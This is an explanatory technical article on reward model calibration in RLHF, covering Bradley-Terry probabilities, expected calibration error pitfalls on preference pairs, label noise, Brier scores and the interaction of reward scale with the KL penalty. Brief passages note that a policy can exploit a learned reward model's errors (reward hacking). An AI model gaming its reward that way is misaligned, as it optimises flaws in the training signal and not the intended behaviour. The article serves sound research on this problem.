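# Reward Model Calibration and the Trade-off Between Preference Accuracy and Calibration Error

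## What a reward model predicts, and how it can be accurate but badly calibrated

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to improve a language model. They can measure its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two answers the way people do, and its calibration, which is how closely the probabilities implied by its scores match how often people prefer each answer. Further training can improve accuracy while worsening calibration, so developers have to choose when to stop.

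Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, now called the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

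RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages. Where a program can check an answer, for instance by running tests on code, developers can use the result as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on these stages, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a learned reward model is only an approximation and a policy can exploit its errors. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so developers still use learned reward models for it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent open language model, describes both kinds of reward. For tasks without a checker, a reward model outputs its confidence that an answer would beat a fixed reference answer. The developers convert that confidence into a win rate and train on it, so an error in the confidence becomes an error in the reward.

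### From comparisons to probabilities

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred (the "chosen" answer) and which they didn't (the "rejected" answer). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected such pairs at the AI company Anthropic by having crowdworkers chat with language models. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one in separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally.

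Each pair therefore has a single yes-or-no label, which doesn't show what share of people would prefer the chosen answer. The reward model can learn that share only from many similar pairs. These shares matter because people often disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of labels, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. As a rough guide, if every pair split opinion in the same ratio and two judges chose independently, 63% agreement would correspond to a split of about three to one.

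To get from scores to probabilities, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that one item wins is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula for two answers A and B becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

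The difference r(A) − r(B) is the score gap. The right-hand side is the logistic function of that gap, and its value is the preference probability. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1 gives 0.73. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), so a score of 3.2 means nothing without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

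In practice the reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's final internal state into one number. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average over all pairs of

−log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss on a pair is small when the chosen answer leads by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected answer leads.

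Training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of features. Here, the log-odds that people prefer A to B are the score gap, r(A) − r(B). If developers train only the final linear layer, with weights w, and freeze the rest of the network, then r(A) − r(B) = w · (h(A) − h(B)), where h(A) is the internal state that the network computes for answer A. Training is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two internal states, with no constant term because swapping the answers must flip the sign of the gap. When the whole network trains, the features change too, but the loss is still a logistic loss on score gaps.

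The loss also favours truthful probabilities, at least in principle. Suppose that people prefer A in a share q of many comparable cases and the model assigns A the probability p. The average loss is then

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and its derivative with respect to p is zero only at p = q. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph with a short treatment of RLHF, accordingly describes training as adjusting the model's win probabilities until they align with the human win rates in the dataset. The last three words deserve some caution. If a pair occurs only once in the dataset, its win rate there is 0 or 1, whatever the wider population thinks.

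### The sign of the gap and its size

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs held out of training in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Calibration is agreement between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies of preference. In the classifier example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. For a reward model, the equivalent check uses the held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.8, and counts how often people preferred that answer. If they did so in 65% of cases, the model is overconfident, meaning its probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies. If they did so in 95% of cases, it is underconfident. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error (ECE), averages these mismatches over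 groups of predictions.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, treats accuracy and calibration as complementary dimensions. The reason is fairly clear from the Bradley-Terry formula. A pair counts as correct if the chosen answer scores even slightly higher, so accuracy depends only on the sign of the score gap, while calibration depends on its size. The table shows three score gaps before and after multiplying every score by three.

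| Original gap | Preference probability | Tripled gap | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.998 |

Tripling the rewards doesn't change any ranking, so accuracy stays the same. But if the original probabilities were right, the tripled model is overconfident. When it gives an answer a 0.95 probability of being preferred, people prefer the other answer 27% of the time, not the predicted 5%. At the largest reward gap, it predicts that people will prefer the lower-scored answer in about one in 400 pairs, but they do so in about one in eight.

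The effect of tripling a reward model's scores depends on how the developer uses them. In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so tripling the scores never changes the choice. It can change the result of reinforcement learning, where developers usually add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, with a weight β that sets its strength. Zhao proves that the best policy under this combined objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). The odds of answer A against answer B therefore change by a factor of exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β = 1 and a score gap of 1, that factor is about 2.7. Tripling the gap raises it to about 20, which is the same effect as cutting β to a third of its value.

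This describes an optimum that real training only approximates. A developer who tunes β by trial and error will partly correct for a uniform error in scale, but no single β can correct for an error that is large for some kinds of prompt and small for others.

Calibration alone is not enough either. A reward model that gives 0.5 on every pair is perfectly calibrated if the two answers are in random order, but it is useless. Calibration can also hide differences within a group of predictions. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who assigns rain a probability of 0.3 on two kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, and both are equally common, the forecast is calibrated overall but wrong for each kind. A reward model could likewise give 0.65 to both easy and hard pairs and be right on average.

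Accuracy also doesn't measure how informative a model's probabilities are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) compares two spam filters for a mailbox where 80% of messages are spam. One filter gives every message a spam probability of 0.8. The other gives 0.95 to obvious spam and 0.3 to messages that are probably legitimate. Both could be 80% accurate, but the second filter's probabilities carry far more information.

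### Two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state of the model at some point in training. Developers routinely save many checkpoints and then have to choose one. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with checkable rewards, saved one every 50 steps when training its reward models. An invented example shows how accuracy and calibration can favor different checkpoints. To keep the arithmetic short, each checkpoint has the same confidence on every pair. Validation loss is the cross-entropy loss on held-out pairs.

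| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the score gap on every pair | 0.62 | 2.20 |
| Probability given to the favoured answer | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Preference accuracy | 65% | 70% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0.20 |
| Validation loss | 0.647 | 0.765 |

The early checkpoint's loss is −log 0.65 on a pair it ranks correctly and −log 0.35 on a pair it ranks incorrectly. For the later checkpoint, the losses are −log 0.90 and −log 0.10.

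Early: 0.65 × 0.4308 + 0.35 × 1.0498 = 0.647

Later: 0.70 × 0.1054 + 0.30 × 2.3026 = 0.765

Over 100 pairs, the later checkpoint ranks answers better than the early one, with 30 mistakes instead of 35. Its total loss on the pairs it gets right is also lower, at about 7 against 28. But its loss per mistake is more than twice as high, so its mistakes add up to a loss of about 69, against 37 for the early checkpoint. Its average loss is even higher than that of a model that gives 0.5 on every pair, which would be log 2, or 0.693.

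Something similar happens in real training. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer image classifier as it trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. At epoch 250, the 250th pass through the training data, they lowered the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and both the loss and the error rate on test images fell sharply. The loss then rose during the rest of training, while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Reward models also train on a cross-entropy loss, and their predictions can also become more extreme without changing which option gets the highest probability, although image labels are probably much less contested than human preferences.

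Common rules for choosing a checkpoint give different results in such a case. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF tends to produce longer answers, trained its reward models until accuracy on the evaluation pairs stopped rising. In the invented example, that rule would keep the later checkpoint, while choosing by validation loss would keep the earlier one. The later checkpoint is wrong three times as often as its confidence implies, and the loss reflects this fault. But the later checkpoint also ranks answers better, and the fault may lie only in the scale of its scores, which a developer could correct afterwards by temperature scaling (dividing all score gaps by one number fitted on held-out pairs).

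## How calibration error is measured on preference pairs

In the invented example above, each checkpoint had the same confidence on every pair, so its calibration error was the difference between its confidence and its accuracy. Real reward models give a different probability to almost every pair, and most pairs have only one label, so evaluators group pairs with similar predictions and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They usually do this by calculating the expected calibration error (ECE).

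They first run the model on held-out cases and record the probability it gives to some event in each case. They sort these predictions into bins, often ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1. In each bin, they compare the average prediction with how often the event happened. They then average the differences, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the cases:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |fₘ − pₘ|

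Here n is the number of cases, nₘ is the number in bin m, pₘ is the average predicted probability in that bin, and fₘ is the observed frequency. An ECE of 0.10 means the predictions differ from the observed frequencies by ten percentage points on average. Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

It is less obvious what the event should be for a preference pair than for a weather forecast, where it might be rain. The easiest choice gives a misleading calibration error.

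### Listing the chosen answer first

Preference datasets normally store the chosen answer first and the rejected answer second. It is tempting to bin the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen answers. But people preferred the chosen answer in every pair, by definition, so the observed frequency is 1 in every bin. Each bin's gap is then 1 − pₘ, and the whole formula collapses to

1 − (average probability given to the chosen answer)

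Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) pointed out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that a model could reach zero error on a naive calculation of this kind only by being perfectly accurate and completely certain. A well-calibrated model cannot be both when people disagree about which response is better.

They fix this by counting every pair twice, once in each order, and labelling each entry 1 if the chosen answer comes first and 0 if it comes second. The event is now "people preferred the answer listed first", which is true of exactly half the entries. *RewardUQ* does the same for all its calibration measures. An older method, which Shen and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Ben Pikus and co-authors, keeps one entry per pair and bins by the model's confidence in the answer it scores higher. That confidence runs from 0.5 to 1, and the observed frequency in a bin is the model's accuracy on those pairs.

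Suppose that a reward model makes predictions on 200 pairs at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence in the favoured answer | Pairs | Favoured answer was the chosen one | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80 | 44 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0200 |
| 0.80 | 70 | 49 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0350 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.0325 |

The model ranks 134 of the 200 pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. The model is overconfident at every level, and its ECE, the sum of the last column, is 0.0875.

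Counting each pair in both orders gives the same result. The 80 pairs at 0.60 also produce 80 entries at 0.40. People preferred the answer listed first in 36 of these entries, a frequency of 0.45, so the gap is again 0.05. The other two rows produce matching entries at 0.20 and 0.05, so every gap appears twice, with half the weight each time.

Shen and colleagues call the two methods equivalent, which is true if the bins are symmetric around 0.5 and none of them straddles it. With an odd number of bins, the middle one contains both versions of each close pair. Its average prediction and observed frequency are then both exactly 0.5, whatever the model predicts, so errors on those pairs don't count toward the total. With a single bin from 0 to 1, every reward model would have an ECE of zero.

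The faulty calculation gives an error of 0.382 on the same 200 pairs, because the average probability of the chosen answer is 0.618. This error is too high, and it also moves in the wrong direction as calibration changes. The next table compares the model with two variants that rank every pair the same way, one with its probabilities corrected to the observed frequencies and the other with all its score gaps tripled.

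| Model | Confidence at the three levels | Correct ECE | Faulty calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0.55, 0.70, 0.82 | 0 | 0.419 |
| Original | 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.0875 | 0.382 |
| Gaps tripled | 0.77, 0.98, over 0.99 | 0.233 | 0.341 |

The faulty calculation gives the best score to the most overconfident model and the worst score to the perfectly calibrated one. A developer who used it to compare checkpoints could easily conclude that calibration was improving during training when it was getting worse.

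### Noisier labels, lower error

ECE can improve for a bad reason even when it is calculated correctly. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in randomly selected pairs from four public preference datasets. They trained reward models on the altered data, starting from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

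With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, and the worst kept 79%. Calibration error on RewardBench fell. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, ECE dropped from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose that people prefer answer A in a share q of comparable cases, and that the researchers flip a share ε of the labels. The share of training labels that favour A becomes

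(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

which is 0.3 + 0.4q when ε is 0.3. A majority of 90% shrinks to 66%, and even unanimous agreement shrinks to 70%. But any share above one half stays above one half, so the better answer still gets the higher score if there is enough data to learn from. Shen and colleagues saw this in the predictions, which moved towards 0.5 as they added noise and mostly didn't reverse.

If the original reward model had been well calibrated on RewardBench, this shrinking would have made it underconfident and raised its ECE. The ECE instead fell by more than half, so the original model was almost certainly overconfident, and the noise cancelled part of that error. The lower ECE is therefore not a sign of better data. Temperature scaling also shrinks score gaps, but without corrupting labels or changing rankings.

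The 200-pair example shows how little can be concluded from the fall in ECE alone. If the model's probabilities matched its training labels and were too high only on the test pairs, flipping 30% of the training labels would change its probabilities from 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.54, 0.62 and 0.68. If the rankings stayed the same, ECE would fall from 0.0875 to 0.067, but the model would now be underconfident at every level.

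### Diagrams, bins and sample size

A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error. It plots the average prediction in each bin on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. When evaluators count both orders of each preference pair, a point at (0.80, 0.70) implies another at (0.20, 0.30), so the curve looks the same after a half turn around its centre. As *RewardUQ* explains, an overconfident reward model produces a curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident one produces an S-shaped curve.

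Some published diagrams cover only half the probability range. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models for simulated robots and always stored the preferred behaviour second. Their labels were therefore always 1, and they say this is why their diagrams cover half the range. Binning by the answer the model favours produces this half range. Binning by the probability of the preferred behaviour would have put every point at a frequency of 1.

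The number of bins also affects the result, because opposite errors can cancel when there are too few. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to pairs where people agree with it 70% of the time, and 0.70 to equally many pairs where they agree 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.10 if the two groups fall in separate bins and zero if they share one.

If there are too many bins, each contains few pairs and its observed frequency is mostly chance. ECE adds up absolute differences, so these chance errors can't cancel between bins and they raise the total. Even a perfectly calibrated model that made the same predictions as in the 200-pair example would get an ECE of about 0.037 on average. In that example, the gap of 0.05 at the lowest confidence level is smaller than one standard error (0.055) and could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 0.13 at the highest level is about four standard errors and almost certainly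 isn't.

On 200 pairs with confidence spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of roughly 0.05 with five bins over that range, 0.07 with ten and 0.10 with twenty. This bias shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred times as much data would cut it to a tenth. Counting each pair in both orders doubles the number of entries but adds no information, because the original entry determines the flipped one.

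Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they are computed with similar bins and similar numbers of pairs. Comparing checkpoints on the same held-out pairs removes much of this problem, but a difference of 0.01 on a few hundred pairs still probably means very little.

The weight given to each bin is another choice. *RewardUQ* found that smaller models' predictions cluster around 0.5, so a few central bins can dominate their ECE while rare, confident mistakes hardly affect it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports an alternative that weights every bin equally, regardless of how many cases it contains. The paper is about models that score partial solutions to reasoning problems, but the measure also applies to preference pairs. On the 200 pairs, it would be the plain average of the three gaps, 0.093. It is more sensitive than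 ECE to rare, confident predictions, but also noisier, since a bin with five pairs counts as much as one with five hundred.

### The Brier score

The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. For a reward model, evaluators can use the probability given to the chosen answer and an outcome of 1 for every pair. This would distort ECE, but it doesn't affect the Brier score because the squared error is the same whichever answer comes first.

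The original model in the 200-pair example has a Brier score of 0.218. The version with corrected probabilities scores 0.209, and the version with tripled gaps scores 0.265. A model that gave 0.5 to every pair would score 0.25, so the version with tripled gaps has a worse Brier score than this baseline, although it still ranks 67% of pairs correctly.

When all predictions in a bin are equal, as they are here, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

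Brier score = Σₘ (nₘ / n)(fₘ − pₘ)² + Σₘ (nₘ / n) fₘ(1 − fₘ)

The first sum measures miscalibration and comes to 0.009 for the original model. The second comes to 0.209 and measures refinement error, the part of the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. A model that separates clear cases from contested ones has a low refinement error. The model that always gives 0.5 has no miscalibration, but its refinement error is 0.25. ECE corresponds only to the miscalibration term, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest ECE is a bad rule. Cross-entropy loss splits in a similar way but penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

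Because the Brier score also measures refinement, it can rank models differently from ECE. Zhou and Biyik compared five methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Their own method had the lowest ECE but came second on the Brier score, behind an ensemble of separately trained models. They ran this comparison three times on a single task, so the ranking of the top methods may be unreliable.

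### Probability bounds

Some reward models also give each answer's score an uncertainty range, such as 1.0 ± 0.3, that reflects how limited their training data was. *RewardUQ* converts these ranges into bounds on the preference probability. The upper bound for A over B combines the highest plausible score for A with the lowest for B, and the lower bound does the reverse. If A scores 1.0 ± 0.3 and B scores 0 ± 0.2, the score gap is 1.0, with a range of 0.5 to 1.5. The preference probability is then 0.73, with bounds of 0.62 and 0.82.

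Bounds are wrong only if the observed frequency falls outside them, so the framework measures each side separately. Its expected lower calibration error bins the lower bounds and counts only the amounts by which they exceed the observed frequency:

ELCE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × max(lower boundₘ − fₘ, 0)

The expected upper calibration error does the same for upper bounds that fall below the observed frequency. The lower and upper errors are always equal on preference pairs because the evaluation set contains each pair in both orders. For example, a lower bound of 0.62 on the chance that people prefer A is also an upper bound of 0.38 on the chance that they prefer B. *RewardUQ* therefore reports a single number, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE).

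A model could get an EBCE of zero by giving bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair. To penalise such vagueness, *RewardUQ* also counts how often a model is confident, meaning that the score ranges of the two answers don't overlap. Its ranking score compares confidence on correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs:

RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

T and F are the numbers of correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident pairs in each group. With α = 0, the score depends only on the proportion of each group that is confident, so a model with poor accuracy can still score well. With α = 1, the score is the share of all pairs that are confident and right minus the share that are confident and wrong. The researchers chose α = 0.2. A model that ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, 40 of them confidently, and makes 6 confident mistakes would score 40/76 − 6/44, or 0.39.

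To choose training settings, they discarded any with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, then ranked the rest by RS. Lowering a model's ECE from 0.04 to 0.01 therefore did not improve its rank. Ignoring such differences seems sensible given the sampling error. Their validation set had about 1,000 pairs, and if confidence were spread evenly over five bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02.

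### Getting every pair right

These bin-based measures assess groups of pairs, and as the earlier weather example showed, a model can be right on average across a group but wrong about every member of it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard called pairwise calibration. For each pair, the predicted share of people who prefer an answer should match the actual share. The error is the average squared difference between the two.

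The actual share is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it by asking several people about the same pair. Few public datasets allow this. The three human-labelled datasets that Halpern and colleagues used average between 3.5 and 7.6 annotators per pair, and a fourth, with ten labels per pair, takes them from models. Small panels add an error of their own. If a share q of people prefer A and n of them vote independently, the observed share differs from q by an average squared error of

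q(1 − q) / n

For q = 0.7 and four annotators, this term is 0.0525, equivalent to a typical miss of 23 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the measured error equals the true error plus the average of this term, so even a perfect model has a measured error above zero.

The extra term doesn't depend on the model, however, so single labels can still show which of two models is closer to the true shares. With one label per pair, the measured error is the Brier score. If model X has a lower Brier score than model Y on a large set of pairs, then X's probabilities have a lower average squared error relative to each pair's true share. Measuring the size of either model's error takes at least two labels on some pairs, so that researchers can estimate how much people disagree.

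Their solution is an ensemble in which each reward model votes for one response in a pair, and the share of votes a response receives is its predicted probability of being preferred. On their four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat any single model that predicts only 0 or 1. But a single model that outputs Bradley-Terry probabilities can also predict values between 0 and 1, so this comparison doesn't show that the ensemble would beat it.

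Measured calibration error also depends on what the labels represent. Many datasets reduce several votes to one majority label. If 60% of people prefer A in each of many pairs, the majority label is always A, and a model that correctly predicts 0.60 appears underconfident by 0.40. *DualEval* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) measured a similar effect with a statistical model that predicts which of two language models will give the better answer. That model's ECE was 0.01 to 0.03 against target probabilities, and 0.07 to 0.16 against the same targets rounded to a win or a loss. The targets came from a reward model rather than human votes, but the arithmetic would be the same with votes.

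Pairwise calibration also doesn't determine how well a model predicts choices among three or more answers. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated on smaller subsets of answers and still give the wrong probabilities for complete rankings. This is true even of the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. The error could matter in best-of-N selection if a developer wants to know how likely people are to agree with the model's choice.

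Researchers also use "calibrated" in ways that have little to do with ECE. InfAlign trains policies for later use with procedures such as best-of-N selection. It calibrates a reward by replacing it with the answer's rank among the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. CHARM uses language models' Elo ratings from a public leaderboard to adjust reward models that overrate particular language models' answers. PPO-M and PPO-C are reinforcement learning methods that aim to make a policy's stated confidence match how often it is correct.

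## Anthropic's 2022 preference models and the argument for calibrated scores

Bai and colleagues published an early calibration test of reward models for a chat assistant, which they called preference models. They trained these models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly with a single pass through the comparisons. They normally held out 5% of the data for testing, but raised this to 35% for the calibration study to get better statistics. The dataset had about 140,000 pairs, so the larger test set would have contained roughly 49,000.

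They grouped the test pairs by score gap and plotted each group's accuracy against the gap, along with the logistic curve, which shows the accuracy a calibrated model would have. The plot is a reliability diagram with the score gap on the horizontal axis instead of the probability computed from it. Points below the curve indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The models trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Those trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly underconfident. The researchers judged both results by eye, without calculating an expected calibration error (ECE). The plot pools all prompts, so it can't show whether the harmlessness comparisons caused the worse fit.

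In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) ran a similar check while developing a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. They split a set of comparisons in half, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and tested each model on the other half. Average accuracy was 67%, and they concluded from the same kind of plot that their reward model was well calibrated. Ordinary training can therefore produce a reward model that is close to calibrated. But these models were also trained for only one pass through their data, so neither study shows how longer training affects calibration.

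### From calibrated scores to a predictable win rate

Bai and colleagues tested calibration because they planned to use the scores as rewards. If score gaps match real preference probabilities, a policy whose answers score one point higher than the starting model's should win about 73% of comparisons against it, equivalent to a gain of about 174 Elo points. The researchers limited this prediction to cases where the people judging the policy resemble the crowdworkers and the policy's scores stay within the tested range.

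Reinforcement learning makes the second condition harder to meet because it pushes scores upwards. The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons between answers from the earliest models, but only 67% accurate on answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. This drop doesn't prove that the model was miscalibrated, because good answers tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should be right less often when the gap between two scores is small.

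A direct comparison with human choices is stronger evidence. Crowdworkers compared versions of the policy saved at different points in training, and the Elo scores based on their choices were well below those predicted from the reward model. Much of the gap arose because the predicted scores were for single replies added to conversations that other models had started, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the competing policies throughout.

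Preferences may also not fit on a single scale. Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B, B scores 2 points higher than C, and both gaps are calibrated. The scores then imply a gap of 4 between A and C, or a 98% chance that people prefer A to C. Bai and colleagues expected the real figure to be lower. A good fit on held-out pairs is therefore not enough to predict the win rate of a heavily trained policy.

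The researchers used the score directly as the reward for simplicity and because earlier work had, but wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so. They suspected that penalising bad answers more heavily might be better. Their argument for calibration is mainly about how to interpret a reward, and it leaves open whether calibration improves the trained policy.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

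The effect on the policy depends on the training objective. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and π(y) the probability under the trained policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. Zhao's formula for the best policy, with the normalising constant included, is

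π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore π*.

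This optimum multiplies the starting policy's odds of giving answer A rather than answer B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), a result that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives in logarithmic form. When β = 1, this factor equals the reward model's predicted odds that people prefer A to B. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and the reward model predicts that 73% of people prefer A, the optimal policy gives A 73% of the times it gives one of the two.

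In the earlier example, tripling the score gap had the same effect on this optimum as cutting β to a third. The same is true of any factor c, because multiplying all rewards by c and dividing β by c give the same objective apart from a constant factor:

c × reward − β × KL = c × (reward − (β/c) × KL)

The two versions therefore rank all policies identically. If a reward model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, a developer can undo the error by multiplying β by that factor or by using temperature scaling before training. The gradients grow by a factor of c, so the learning rate may need adjusting.

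Two training methods with the same optimum can still perform differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the penalty in stages. One resets the reference policy to the latest policy at each stage, and the other keeps the original reference but lowers β. Both would have the same optimum at each stage if the earlier stages had converged, but the resets worked better in practice.

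Retuning β fails when overconfidence varies. Suppose that the true score gap between a good and a bad answer is 1 on both coding and advice prompts, but the reward model gives a gap of 1 on coding and 3 on advice. If the starting policy gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the better one this often:

| Scores and penalty | Coding | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| True scores, β = 1 | 73% | 73% |
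| Model's scores, β = 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Model's scores, β = 3 | 58% | 73% |

With β = 1 the policy changes too much on advice, and with β = 3 it changes too little on coding. A separate β for each kind of prompt would fix the problem in this example, if the developer knew which prompts needed a different value. Separate values wouldn't help if the scale varied between kinds of answer to the same prompt, such as long and short ones. Later experiments with mixed preference data have linked calibration error to the quality of the resulting policy.

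The KL penalty may also have little effect. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and the KL divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. In such a run, the policy is probably still far from π* when training ends, and the length of training limits how far it moves more than β does.

### The case for order alone

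Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, not produce accurate probabilities, because its purpose is to identify better answers. Their condition, order consistency, is that the learned reward is higher for answer A than for answer B whenever the true reward is. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition, however badly it distorts the probabilities. They point out that people widely use neural classifiers for their accuracy even though the classifiers are overconfident.

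The argument is correct for best-of-N selection. Any increasing transformation of the scores keeps the same answer on top, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. The reward model in the table would therefore select the same answers as a perfectly calibrated one. An error that varies between kinds of answer could change which answer is selected, but only by changing the ranking.

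Some reinforcement learning methods also discard the scale of rewards. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) explain in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group doesn't change the results. This normalization would remove the difference between coding and advice prompts without any tuning. In groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters.

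*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives theoretical support for this. It bounds the expected loss from choosing the wrong answer after n comparisons, and this bound shrinks exponentially in n. The existing bound for recovering the whole optimal policy under a KL penalty shrinks only as 1/n. A tenfold reduction therefore takes a fixed number of extra comparisons for the first bound, but ten times as many comparisons in total for the second. The proof assumes that the best answer to every prompt beats the others by some minimum margin, which is a generous assumption when many answers are nearly tied.

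Sun and colleagues tested their view by training ordinary classifiers to predict, from a single answer, whether it had won its comparison, and using the classifiers' log-odds as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs, with another reward model used in place of human judges, these classifiers generally selected better answers than Bradley-Terry models did, though the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Every run used best-of-N selection, with N = 500, because reinforcement learning would have required too much compute. Best-of-N selection depends only on how the rewards rank the answers, not on the scale of the rewards, so the experiments support the claim for that method but provide no evidence about training with a KL penalty.

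Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that ranking answers correctly isn't enough when a model is trained on the reward. They consider two answers that people would prefer to a good reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Few readers would notice the difference, but the scores differ by about 2.3, so with β = 1, training on raw scores raises the odds of the second answer against the first by a factor of ten. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, the factor is only 1.01, even though both rewards rank all answers to a prompt identically.

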